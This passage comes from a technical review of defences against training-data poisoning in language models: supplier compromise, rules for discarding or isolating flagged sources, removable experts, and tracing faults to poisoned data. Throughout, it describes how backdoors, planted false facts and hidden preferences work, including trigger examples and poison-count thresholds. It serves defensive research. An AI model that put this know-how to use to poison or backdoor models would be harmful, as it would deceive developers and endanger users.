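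The defender can merge identities that share an owner, a bank account or a server, the way investigators linked the Pravda websites. The defender can also make identities harder to create, for example by requiring a contract and checking who receives the payment. Neither measure proves that two suppliers are independent, but each makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many suppliers.

### Compromised suppliers

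A supplier with a good record may deliver poisoned data after an intruder takes over its systems. The provenance label is still correct, and the signature is also valid if the intruder has the supplier's signing key. The supplier's past reliability therefore doesn't guarantee that its new data is safe.

Recent breaches show how this could happen, although none described here is a known case of poisoned training data. In October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, found that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the effect on three customers. Uber says the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and Uber's alerts never fired. At the coding tool company Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records of coding agents' work. Those records contained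 further credentials, and the attack ended with a tampered software extension. Notion says the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that this was the second security incident Fireworks had disclosed.

Attackers also target companies that supply training data. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and check such data, lost Meta's business because of a breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). An intruder at such a company might be able to change examples before the company delivers them.

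The defender can regain some protection by treating each delivery as a separate source. Suppose a vendor has sent ten clean deliveries of 5,000 examples, and an intruder plants 250 poisoned examples in the eleventh. The poisoned examples make up 0.45 percent of everything the vendor has sent, but 5 percent of the latest delivery, so they are easier to detect when the defender compares that delivery with the earlier ones. This doesn't work if the intruder had access from the start or adds a little poison to every delivery.

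Buying similar data from several vendors also helps, because consensus training can then suppress what a model would learn from only one vendor's data. David recommends limiting what each vendor's keys can open and practising how to cut a vendor off quickly. Cutting off a vendor of training data also requires being able to find everything it supplied.

### When only the label is left

Sometimes a defender can't detect poison from the content of the data and has to rely on the provenance record. Suppose a vendor discovers in June that an intruder was in its systems from March to May. If the intruder planted data like those in Phantom Transfer, the developer has little hope of picking out the bad examples, even knowing exactly what to look for. But if the developer recorded delivery dates, it can set aside everything delivered in those three months. The dates are useful here because the vendor's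 discovery gave the developer a reason for suspicion from outside the data.

Without such a warning, the label alone doesn't tell the developer which source to suspect. The developer then has to find a difference between sources, in either the data or the models trained on them, and there may not be one. Suppose all the vendors use the same language model to help write their examples, and that model has a hidden preference. Every vendor's data then teach the preference, so leaving out one vendor changes little, and consensus training keeps the preference because it is common to all the sources. Even if the records name the language model, the developer has no unaffected source for comparison and would need data written by people or a different model.

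Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what enters the corpus, but they doubt that filters can catch nearly every poisoned document. They consider it more practical to limit what the agent can do by restricting its access, asking a person to approve risky commands, and screening each action before it runs. These measures can stop a harmful command regardless of which source the model learned it from. They help much less when a model praises one country too often, because each answer may look too harmless to block.

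## Deciding whether to discard, down-weight or isolate a flagged source

A flagged source may be honest but unusual, like the city's sensor beside the paint shop. The honest sources that look most unusual are often rare and irreplaceable. Discarding enough honest sources can leave a model worse off than having no defence, as happened in one of the 2017 tests on simulated devices.

### A rule for keeping or discarding

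Let p be the probability that a flagged source is poisoned, H the harm it would do if it is, and V the value the model would lose without it if it is honest. The defender should discard the source when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

or, equivalently, when p is greater than V / (V + H).

The probability p that a flagged source is poisoned can be much lower than the test's accuracy. Suppose 1 source in 100 is poisoned, and the test flags 90 percent of poisoned sources and 5 percent of honest ones. Among 10,000 sources it flags 90 poisoned and 495 honest ones, so p is about 15 percent. A flag is even weaker evidence against a kind of source the test handles badly, such as sites written in a dialect. If all 10,000 sources are of that kind and the test flags half of the honest ones, it flags 4,950 honest sources along with the 90 poisoned ones, and p is under 2 percent.

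The table applies the rule to two flagged sources, with p at 15 percent for both. One is a vendor that supplies a fifth of a developer's fine-tuning data, all of it ordinary chat examples that other vendors also sell. The other is a small archive that holds most of the digitised text in some language. The units are arbitrary.

| | Vendor | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if poisoned and kept (H) | 100 | 100 |
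| Value lost if honest and discarded (V) | 5 | 300 |
| Expected loss from keeping it | 15 | 15 |
| Expected loss from discarding it | 4.25 | 255 |
| Discard if p is above | 4.8% | 75% |

The developer should drop the vendor and keep the archive. An investigation that settled the question would be worth up to 4.25 units for the vendor and 15 for the archive, because the developer expects to lose that much without it, even after making the better choice. Investigators should therefore spend more time on the archive, although it is the smaller source.

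The hardest number to supply is H. If the archive might contain a backdoor that could do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold falls from 75 to 2.9 percent, and the rule says to discard it. But the developer has other options. For any response, the expected loss is

p × (harm that remains) + (1 − p) × (value lost) + cost of the response

With H at 10,000, the expected loss is 1,500 from keeping the archive and 255 from discarding it. If the developer could isolate the archive with a method that prevents 99 percent of the harm, sacrifices 10 percent of the value and adds 20 units of overhead, the expected loss would be 15 + 25.5 + 20, or about 61. In practice, the choice depends mostly on whether any real method comes close to those figures.

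### What a model loses with a source

A source's size is a poor guide to V. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources. They grouped the sources into nine categories and, for each category, pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the other eight. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how each model's score differed from that of a model trained on all nine categories.

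| Category removed | Share of the data | Change in average score | Change on biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −4.6 |
| Code | 19% | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Other academic text | 13% | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 7% | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.2 |
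| Social media | 1% | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Removing the books did far more damage than removing the code, which took up nearly three times as much of the data. But none of the questions required programming, so the result is little evidence of how much code helps a model that has to write it. An average can also hide a large loss in one subject. Removing PubMed lowered the score by only 1.2 points overall but by 5.8 on biomedical questions, a larger drop than removing all of Common Crawl caused.

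Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since each row comes from a single model. For example, removing Wikipedia raised the score on one group of questions by 7.2, which is hard to explain except by chance.

More recent work suggests that a large web corpus can lose many sources without much effect on benchmark scores. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8 percent of the tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.5 percent on ten general benchmarks with those sites and 42.8 percent without them. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, about 4 percent of what remained, gave an average of 42.6 percent.

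Again, some losses did not show up in the average. The models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on false statements designed to fool a model. In a separate experiment that added sites back late in training, medical sites made a noticeable difference.

Fan and colleagues attribute the small effect of removing the news publishers partly to republication. After they removed the New York Times, documents sharing a long passage with its articles were still three quarters as common as before. Discarding an honest source by mistake is therefore less worrying, since copies of its text often remain elsewhere, but copies of a poisoned article would remain too.

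### Unusual writing and small languages

Source-removal experiments cover large, mainstream categories, so the evidence on rarer kinds of text comes from studies of filters developers already use to remove low-quality or offensive pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that every such filter reflects a judgment about whose writing is good, and reports that lists of banned words disproportionately exclude text by and about minority groups.

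Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, compared how 16 automated filters scored web pages in African American Language and pages in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. Such text was already scarce, making up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in most of the corpora they examined.

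Their counts for C4, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, show how uneven the losses can be. A list of banned words reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8 percent. Documents that a classifier identified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 percent. Some of the removed documents were offensive or stereotyped texts that the list was meant to catch. The classifier is also unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the language in fewer than half of the texts, so the true loss could be larger or smaller than 37 percent.

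These filters judge one page at a time. A test that judges whole sources could be harsher, because a site written in a dialect would score badly on nearly every page and the defender might drop all of it. As a precaution, a defender can check who is behind the flagged sources before deleting them. *AboutMe* (2024) used website authors' descriptions of themselves to study the effects of ten quality and English-language filters. Reading such descriptions on flagged sites would help show whether most of the authors share a region or profession.

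One reason smaller languages are more exposed to poisoning is that an attacker needs less material. Suppose a corpus has a billion English documents and a million in a smaller language. A thousand false articles would make up 0.0001 percent of the English documents but 0.1 percent of those in the smaller language. Graf and colleagues argue that poison could saturate a lower-resource language more easily for this reason, though they did not measure it. The argument applies to attacks that depend on the share of poisoned text, such as those that spread a false belief. It does not apply to a backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, in any language.

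The second is that a small language has fewer sources to compare and fewer to replace any that are discarded. If five sites supply most of the text, an attacker who controls three has a majority, and wrongly discarding one honest site loses a fifth of the data. Text can be concentrated in a few sources even in a language with a sizeable publishing industry. The Norwegian data assembled for *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) include about 492,000 books and 46.8 million newspaper documents, and the books contain twice as much text as the newspapers. Wrongly discarding one library's scanned books could therefore remove more Norwegian text than discarding every newspaper.

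### Poison that harms one group

Average scores can hide a source's harm as well as its value. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) looks for sources that would make a model unfair, even if they hardly affect its accuracy. It measures unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction, such as a high income.

For each pair of sources, the method, also called FLEA, adds together the discrepancy, the *disparity* and the difference in the proportion of women. The disparity is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's unfairness on one source and on the other. To estimate it, the defender trains a classifier to predict each person's gender on one source and the opposite gender on the other. If one classifier can do both, some model would favour men on one source and women on the other, so the disparity is large.

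With 51 sources, FLEA then measures the distance from each source to its 26th-nearest, counting the source itself as the first, and keeps the 26 sources with the smallest distances. If at least 26 sources are honest, a bad source can get through only by resembling some of them, as with the learner that Konstantinov and colleagues proposed. Iofinova and colleagues prove that, with that honest majority and enough data, both accuracy and fairness are protected, apart from an error that grows with the differences between honest sources.

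The test used US census data, divided by state into 51 sources. The table gives accuracy and fairness in percent, where a fairness of 100 means no gap between men and women. Each figure is the worst result across eleven kinds of manipulation.

| Corrupted sources, out of 51 | No filter: accuracy / fairness | FLEA: accuracy / fairness | Honest sources only: accuracy / fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4 / 93.4 | 75.4 / 99.4 | 75.2 / 99.5 |
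| 10 | 73.7 / 87.0 | 75.4 / 99.5 | 75.2 / 99.6 |
| 20 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 75.3 / 99.7 |
| 25 | 58.2 / 73.9 | 74.0 / 94.2 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

With ten corrupted sources and no filter, accuracy was only 1.5 points lower than with honest data, but fairness was 12.6 points lower. A defender who watched only accuracy might decide the corrupted sources were harmless enough to keep. The earlier filter by Konstantinov and colleagues, which uses only discrepancy, had no noticeable effect on this data.

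FLEA achieves this by deliberately discarding honest sources. It keeps 26 of the 51 however many are corrupted, so with ten bad sources it discards at least 15 of the 41 honest ones. This did no harm here because the states resemble one another and a simple model doesn't need all the data. It would work poorly for a collection with irreplaceable sources, because it discards the honest sources furthest from the rest first. FLEA also trains two classifiers for every pair of sources, which comes to 2,550 for 51 sources and about a million for 1,000.

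### Discarding annotators

Developers use preference data, which are people's ratings of prompts or of models' answers, to teach a model what people want. Each annotator is a source. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing annotators who contradict themselves can change what a model learns from the data.

The researchers studied two existing data sets, including PluriHarms, in which 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in each pair. In 36 percent of 673 comparisons, the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

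The researchers also scored each annotator's inconsistency within broader themes. In small groups of raters, which are typical of preference data, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

The paper's abstract also says that filtering moved mean ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results instead compare two groups of annotators. The more consistent half gave ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally often, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points, which is still a large change for what looks like routine quality control.

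Removing the inconsistent annotators makes the data stricter, because they were more permissive, but it is unclear whether the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on them would improve. The link between inconsistency and permissiveness could come partly from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude one section of the population.

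It may be better to remove some exchanges and keep the annotators. In the other data set, PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange twice and given very different scores. In 25 of these, the exchange contained nothing to have a stable opinion about. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. A developer can drop such exchanges for all annotators without losing anyone's views on harder subjects.

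### Reviewing a sample by hand

Human review can often settle whether a flagged source is poisoned or merely unusual, and it takes little time if the poison is plentiful and visible. If 5 percent of a source's examples are poisoned, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 0.5 percent, the reviewer would need about 600 examples for the same chance. A reviewer may be able to read a small source in full. At two minutes a page, a 5,000-page archive takes about 170 hours, which is reasonable if the archive is irreplaceable and the developer can find someone fluent in its language.

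Preference data is harder to review because there is often no right answer. The usual method is to have an expert rate the same items and measure how often the annotator agrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with its proposed alternative, which is to check whether annotators agree with their own earlier ratings.

If 60 percent of careful people prefer the first of two answers, a careful annotator and a careful expert would agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while an annotator who flipped a coin would agree with the expert 50 percent of the time. That gap reaches two standard deviations after about 2,500 items. If a careful annotator repeats their own earlier answer 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the coin-flipper, the gap reaches two standard deviations after about six items.

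However, Liu and colleagues designed their method for tired or careless annotators and assume no bad intent. An attacker who always favours the same product will pass a self-consistency check. Human review of any kind also misses poison that looks clean in every example, such as the hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong should lower p, but by less if the suspected poison would be hard to see.

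### Keeping part of a source, or giving it less weight

Sometimes the provenance record shows which part of a source is suspect. A developer can then keep a website's articles and drop its comments, or keep a vendor's deliveries from before a break-in. This loses little if the poison is confined to that part and the part is labeled correctly.

Which data is removed matters more than how much. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality classifier to remove the worst 27 percent of C4, the average score on their questions rose by 1.2. When they removed the best 27 percent instead, it fell by 3.1. But the classifier isn't reliable on every subject. It rated medical and academic text among the lowest in quality, yet removing PubMed hurt biomedical answers more than removing any other category did.

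If no label marks the suspect part of a source, the defender can still reduce the weight of the whole source, for instance with the formula that balances discrepancy against the amount of data. The simplest way is to train on a random portion of the source. This weakens attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the data, but it does much less against a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents. If a source contains 1,000 poisoned documents and 250 are enough for the attack, the defender would have to drop more than three quarters of the source before the attack began to fail, and would lose the same fraction of its honest text.

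### Components that the developer can remove later

A developer who can't decide before training whether to discard a flagged source can train a separate part of the model on it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model built this way. It was designed to let organisations contribute private data and withdraw it later, but it would also let a developer withdraw a source that turned out to be poisoned.

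FlexOlmo is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router decides which of them to use for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so every source influences all of them. Shi and colleagues train them separately:

1. They train an ordinary model on public data and freeze it.
2. For each additional data set, they copy the blocks that will become an expert and train only the copy, alongside the frozen original. This teaches the new expert to work with the public one.
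3. They also train a list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text the new expert handles.
4. They combine all the experts and their router entries into one model.

To remove a data set, the developer deletes its expert and its router entry. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model, because no other expert has learned from that data.

The main version combined a public model of 7 billion parameters with seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text, such as news, code or mathematics. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. Discarding a clean source by mistake would therefore have narrow effects, and the developer could reverse it by putting the expert back.

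Keeping the data apart can lower a model's scores and increase the computation needed to run it. In a smaller test with four data sets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A conventional mixture of experts trained on all the same data reached 51.5, but used twice as much computation for training. With equal computation, and so half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computation to run as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

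Shi and colleagues did not test the design against poison. A poisoned expert can still produce bad outputs until the developer removes it, and the router will send it exactly the kind of text it was trained on. An optional last step adjusts all the router entries together while every expert is present, so a bad expert could also affect the entries that remain after its removal. Skipping that step lowered the average from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss if the goal is to remove a source completely.

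The design could also make the leave-one-source-out test much easier. Once the experts exist, a developer can test the model without any of them by switching them off. Seven added experts allow 128 combinations, few enough to try them all, so the test could catch two poisoned sources even when removing either one alone changes little. But this works only for a handful of large sources. A small archive can't supply anything like 50 billion tokens, and a web crawl has far too many sites to give each its own expert. A developer could put all the doubtful sites into one quarantine expert, but might then have to delete the clean sites along with the poisoned ones.

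### Training with source labels

Another approach trains one model on every source but labels each document with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes MeCo, which puts the source's web address at the start of each document. Near the end of training, MeCo leaves the addresses out so the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33 percent faster. Adding a suitable label to the prompt also improved the model's performance and reduced harmful outputs.

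Labelling each training page with its web address lets the model learn how content differs between sites. If a claim appears only on the Pravda network's pages, the model may associate it with those addresses and repeat it less often when the prompt carries the label of a reliable source. The defender wouldn't have to decide in advance which sources are bad, and could keep honest but unusual sites.

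This remains a hope, because the reported benefits concern training speed, task performance and harmful outputs, not planted poison. The final stage of training is a particular worry, since it teaches the model to write without any label and may spread what it learned from bad sources. An attacker who owns a site could also put its address in a prompt to call up whatever the site taught the model, or might begin a page with the address of a trusted site, unless the developer marks genuine labels in a way that ordinary text can't copy. For now, source labels are better used alongside the other responses than in place of them.

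### Which response suits which case

| Case | Response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large source that others can replace | Discard it | Copies of its text may remain elsewhere |
| Suspicion limited to one part, such as comments or recent deliveries | Drop that part and keep the rest | Depends on accurate labels within the source |
| Poison likely to be plentiful and visible | Review a random sample, then decide | Misses sparse or clean-looking poison |
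| Possible slant or general loss of quality | Reduce the source's weight | Loses honest text in proportion |
| Possible backdoor in a source of ordinary value | Discard it | A false alarm wastes the whole source |
| Large, valuable source that remains in doubt | Train it as a removable component | Can do harm until removed, and takes more computation to run |
| Small, irreplaceable source | Have a fluent reader check all of it, and keep what passes | Slow, and blind to hidden preferences |
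| Inconsistent annotator | Drop questions that nobody has a stable view on, and check how the labels change before removing the person | Doesn't catch a consistent attacker |
| Many websites of uncertain reliability | Add source labels in training, alongside other measures | Unproven against poison |

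## Tracing a fault in a trained model back to its source

Sometimes poisoned data gets past every check, and the developer finds out only when the finished model misbehaves. Data attribution estimates which training examples contributed to the bad output, and the developer can then look up the source of each example in the provenance records.

The direct method is to retrain the model without each example and see whether the output changes. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider this far too expensive for language models, and note that even approximate versions take hundreds of training runs. Most methods use gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, gives the standard estimate, called an influence function, as

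influence of example z on output t ≈ −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for the training example, g(t) is the gradient for the bad output, and H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. A strongly negative value means training on z made the bad output more likely. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for large models researchers approximate it or leave it out. Without H, the score measures how well the two gradients line up.

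### Poison Forensics

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) describe what they believe was the first system for tracing an attack on a neural network to the poisoned data that caused it. They search for groups of examples, because most attacks need many poisoned examples and each one contributes little. When they instead scored examples one at a time with an influence function, precision and recall were below 69 percent on a small image data set. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

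Their own system starts with an input that the model misclassified, the wrong label it gave, the model and all the training data.

1. For each training example, calculate how the parameters of the model's last layer would change if the model forgot the example. "Forgetting" means giving every possible label the same probability.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
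3. Make a copy of the model forget one cluster, while training it to keep its answers on everything else.
4. Give the copy the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original was, clear the cluster and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples again and repeat. When the test clears neither cluster, the examples that are left are the suspects.

Forgetting innocent data makes the attack slightly stronger, because the poison becomes a larger share of the data the model retains. In one test, the probability of the wrong label, calculated from the average loss, was about 91 percent in the original model. It rose to 98 percent after the model forgot an innocent cluster and fell to 0.1 percent after it forgot a poisoned one.

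Shan and colleagues tested the system on nine combinations of attack and data set, with 1,000 misclassifications for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was between 98.4 and 99.8 percent. Recall, the share of the poison that the system found, was between 96.8 and 99.9 percent. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. The poison that the system missed seems to have had little effect. In one attack, removing the missed images lowered the success rate by 0.08 percent, compared with 1.02 percent for the same number of poisoned images chosen at random.

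Even at this precision, the system can cast some suspicion on honest suppliers. In one ImageNet test, a tenth of the images were poisoned and precision was 99.1 percent, so the system flagged about 1,150 clean images. An honest supplier of 1 percent of the clean images would have had about 12 of its 11,500 images flagged. An investigator should therefore compare the share of each supplier's images that were flagged before accusing anyone.

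### Tracing faults in language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace faults through a language model's activations, or internal state. For each training example, they record the state at the end of the prompt and how the state at the start of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. They do the same for the bad output, then rank the training examples by similarity to it.

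Four faults were planted in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows what share of the top *k* examples in the ranking were poisoned, where *k* is the number of poisoned examples planted. The ranges cover the three models.

| Planted fault | Poison in the training set | Their method | Best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 250 of 5,000 | 97–99% | 24–29% |
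| Backdoor with the trigger "TY" | 250 of 5,000 | Over 99% | 5–8% |
| "Na" as the symbol for silver | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% | 39–53% |
| Korea in place of Canada | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 34–45% |

The competing methods did little better on the backdoor than the 5 percent expected by chance. Tracing harmful answers took 22 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model and about five hours with a 70-billion-parameter one.

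These tests were fairly easy because the poison was plentiful and obviously different from the ordinary instructions around it. An investigator who knew the trigger could have found the backdoor examples by searching for "TY".

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, looked for much scarcer poison. They attacked a code-completion model to make it suggest insecure code, usually by planting 20 files among 80,000 clean ones. Their system, CodeTracer, needs no gradients, which developers of large models rarely keep. A language model first describes what is unsafe about the bad completion. A smaller model then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each does the same unsafe thing.

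CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files and took about 47 seconds and $0.33 to investigate each bad completion. Removing the files it flagged reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17 and 89 percent to at most 3 percent.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places. But whenever the attacker had planted only 20 files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. Some of those clean files may contain the kind of insecure code CodeTracer is designed to detect, since honest programmers write it too.

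Poison Forensics did badly in the same tests, missing between 17 and 89 percent of the poison. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code imitates ordinary code and so doesn't form a cluster of its own. The poison also made up only 0.025 percent of the data in most of these tests, compared with 10 percent when Shan and colleagues traced image backdoors.

CodeTracer depends on the poison resembling the fault. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where it doesn't. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. For two models with this problem, the researchers compared the gradients of harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure pieces of code and 6,000 similar but secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time in one model, but only 60.4 percent in the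 other, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. Neither model had trained on the secure code, so this was not quite a search through a real training set.

The method is fast. It processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning data set, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

### Innocent examples that look guilty

Attribution methods can wrongly identify data on the same subject as the cause of a fault. Jiao and colleagues tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then adding safe refusals of harmful requests. The table gives results with an 8-billion-parameter model, where a perfect ranking scores 1.

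| Method | Without the refusals | With the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Li and colleagues' method also relies partly on internal states, so its near-perfect scores might fall in the same way against look-alikes of this kind, which they didn't test. Nautival likewise found that gradient attribution was no better at finding planted backdoors than measures that take less compute, such as the size of each example's gradient.

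Classifiers are a better choice than attribution when the poison is visibly harmful. Attribution did better in Jiao and colleagues' test of false facts, in which they changed names to make word matching less useful. The best gradient method ranked 63 percent of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31 percent for a keyword search. No method was best at everything, and in the fine-tuning tests the gradient methods used about 11 times as much computation as random selection.

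Reddy and colleagues ranked the Tulu 3 data by similarity to unsafe answers and removed the top fifth. Two collections that teach models to handle harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, lost about 40 percent of their examples, including plain refusals. A developer who assumed that the top-ranked examples were at fault might have wrongly blamed the suppliers of the safety data.

### From implicated examples to suspect sources

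Suppose a developer lists the 1,000 training examples most implicated in a fault and counts how many came from each source.

| | Large source | Small source | All other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 60% | 0.1% | 39.9% |
| Expected in the list by chance | 600 | 1 | 399 |
| Found in the list | 550 | 90 | 360 |
| Found divided by expected | 0.92 | 90 | 0.90 |

The large source supplied most of the examples on the list only because it supplied most of the data, and it has slightly fewer there than expected. The small source is over-represented ninetyfold and is the one to investigate. Discarding the large source would remove 60 percent of the data and probably leave the fault in place.

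Sources other than the small one appear in the list about as often as they would by chance, so perhaps only 90 of the 1,000 examples had anything to do with the fault. Treating every listed example as poisoned would be wrong about nine times out of ten, but the list still points clearly to the small source.

Even the weak result of 60.4 percent could be enough to identify a poisoned source. Suppose one supplier delivered 100 pieces of insecure code and all the others delivered secure code. If the supplier's examples were no different from the rest, the share of secure examples they outranked would average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about √(1/1,200), or 2.9 percentage points. An average of 60.4 percent is 3.6 standard deviations above that. But a harmless habit shared by all of a supplier's examples, such as an unusual layout, could also raise the average.

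The ratio of found to expected examples is unreliable for very small sources. Suppose 100,000 websites each supply 0.0001 percent of the data. About 100 of them would appear in the list by chance, and each would seem over-represented a thousandfold because of one example. The developer should require several examples from a source and correct for the number of sources compared, as when testing segments before training.

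Adding up the scores of a source's examples doesn't give the effect of removing the source (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026; Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026). If a source supplied 500 poisoned pages and 250 are enough for a backdoor, removing any one page changes almost nothing, so the 500 individual effects could add up to nearly zero even though the source is entirely to blame. The scores can identify a suspect source, but the developer still has to test it.

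### Confirming the source and repairing the model

The most direct check is a leave-one-source-out test, which now only has to remove one suspected source and measure a known fault. Reddy and colleagues compared removing the most implicated fifth of Tulu 3 with removing a random fifth. Against one model, 47.7 percent of a standard set of attacks succeeded after training on all the data, 52.0 percent after training without a random fifth, and 37.0 percent after training without the most implicated fifth. The improvement therefore didn't come merely from training on less data.

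Removing the implicated data can also show that the attribution was too crude. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and others traced toxic language in a small model. Removing the most implicated 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model's perplexity 21 percent worse. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and stray fragments. Suppressing the most implicated 2 percent of tokens during training instead reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

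If the fault remains after the developer retrains the model without the suspected source, another source may contain the same poison. If the fault disappears, the retrained model can replace the faulty one. Poison that entered during fine-tuning takes relatively little compute to remove, since the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Removing poison that entered during pretraining takes much more compute, unless the developer trained a separate, removable component on that source.

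Unlearning, which means training the model further to suppress what it learned from certain data, takes less compute than retraining it without that data. Matlin and colleagues caution that suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge, so it is safer as a temporary fix than as a permanent one.

The developer should also keep the source out of future training sets, along with any other domains its owner runs and any copies of its pages.

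A trace covers only the fault that somebody noticed. Poison Forensics looks for the data behind one misclassification and, by design, does not look for other attacks on the same model. If the training set in the example held two million examples, the small source supplied 2,000, and 1,910 of those were not in the list. They could contain a second backdoor that nobody has triggered. The developer needs to inspect them, anything else the source has supplied, and any other models trained on the source's data.

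Before accusing a supplier, the developer should consider whether somebody has framed it. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a misclassification that the system would trace to an innocent supplier. CodeTracer has a similar weakness because it relies on users to report real faults. Both teams recommend that a person review the evidence. The supplier may also be innocent if an intruder altered its data before delivery.

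### What tracing needs that prevention does not

Tracing can't begin until somebody observes a failure, whereas a defender can compare sources before anything has gone wrong. A backdoor may stay hidden until the attacker uses it, and by then the harm may be done. The developer also has to keep the input and output that revealed the fault, and to check that poison was the cause. Poison Forensics can help with that check. When Shan and colleagues gave it 500 ordinary mistakes and 2,000 inputs they had altered to fool a clean model, it attributed none of them to poison.

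Tracing also depends on records from before training, including an exact copy of the data and the source of each example. Downloading the data again is a poor substitute, because web pages change and attackers can delete what they planted. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers cases where the attacker has deleted the poisoned data, or where an auditor has a public model but not its training data. In either case, the auditor can search the model for triggers but has no examples to trace them to.

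Developers can also save gradients during training, which avoids another pass through the data later. In Nautival's tests, this lengthened fine-tuning by 2.6 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 11.3 percent for one with 6.9 billion. Nautival's system stores the source file with each gradient, so an investigator can group the results by source. A developer who still has the data and the model can compute the gradients after training, but may never recover a missing source label.
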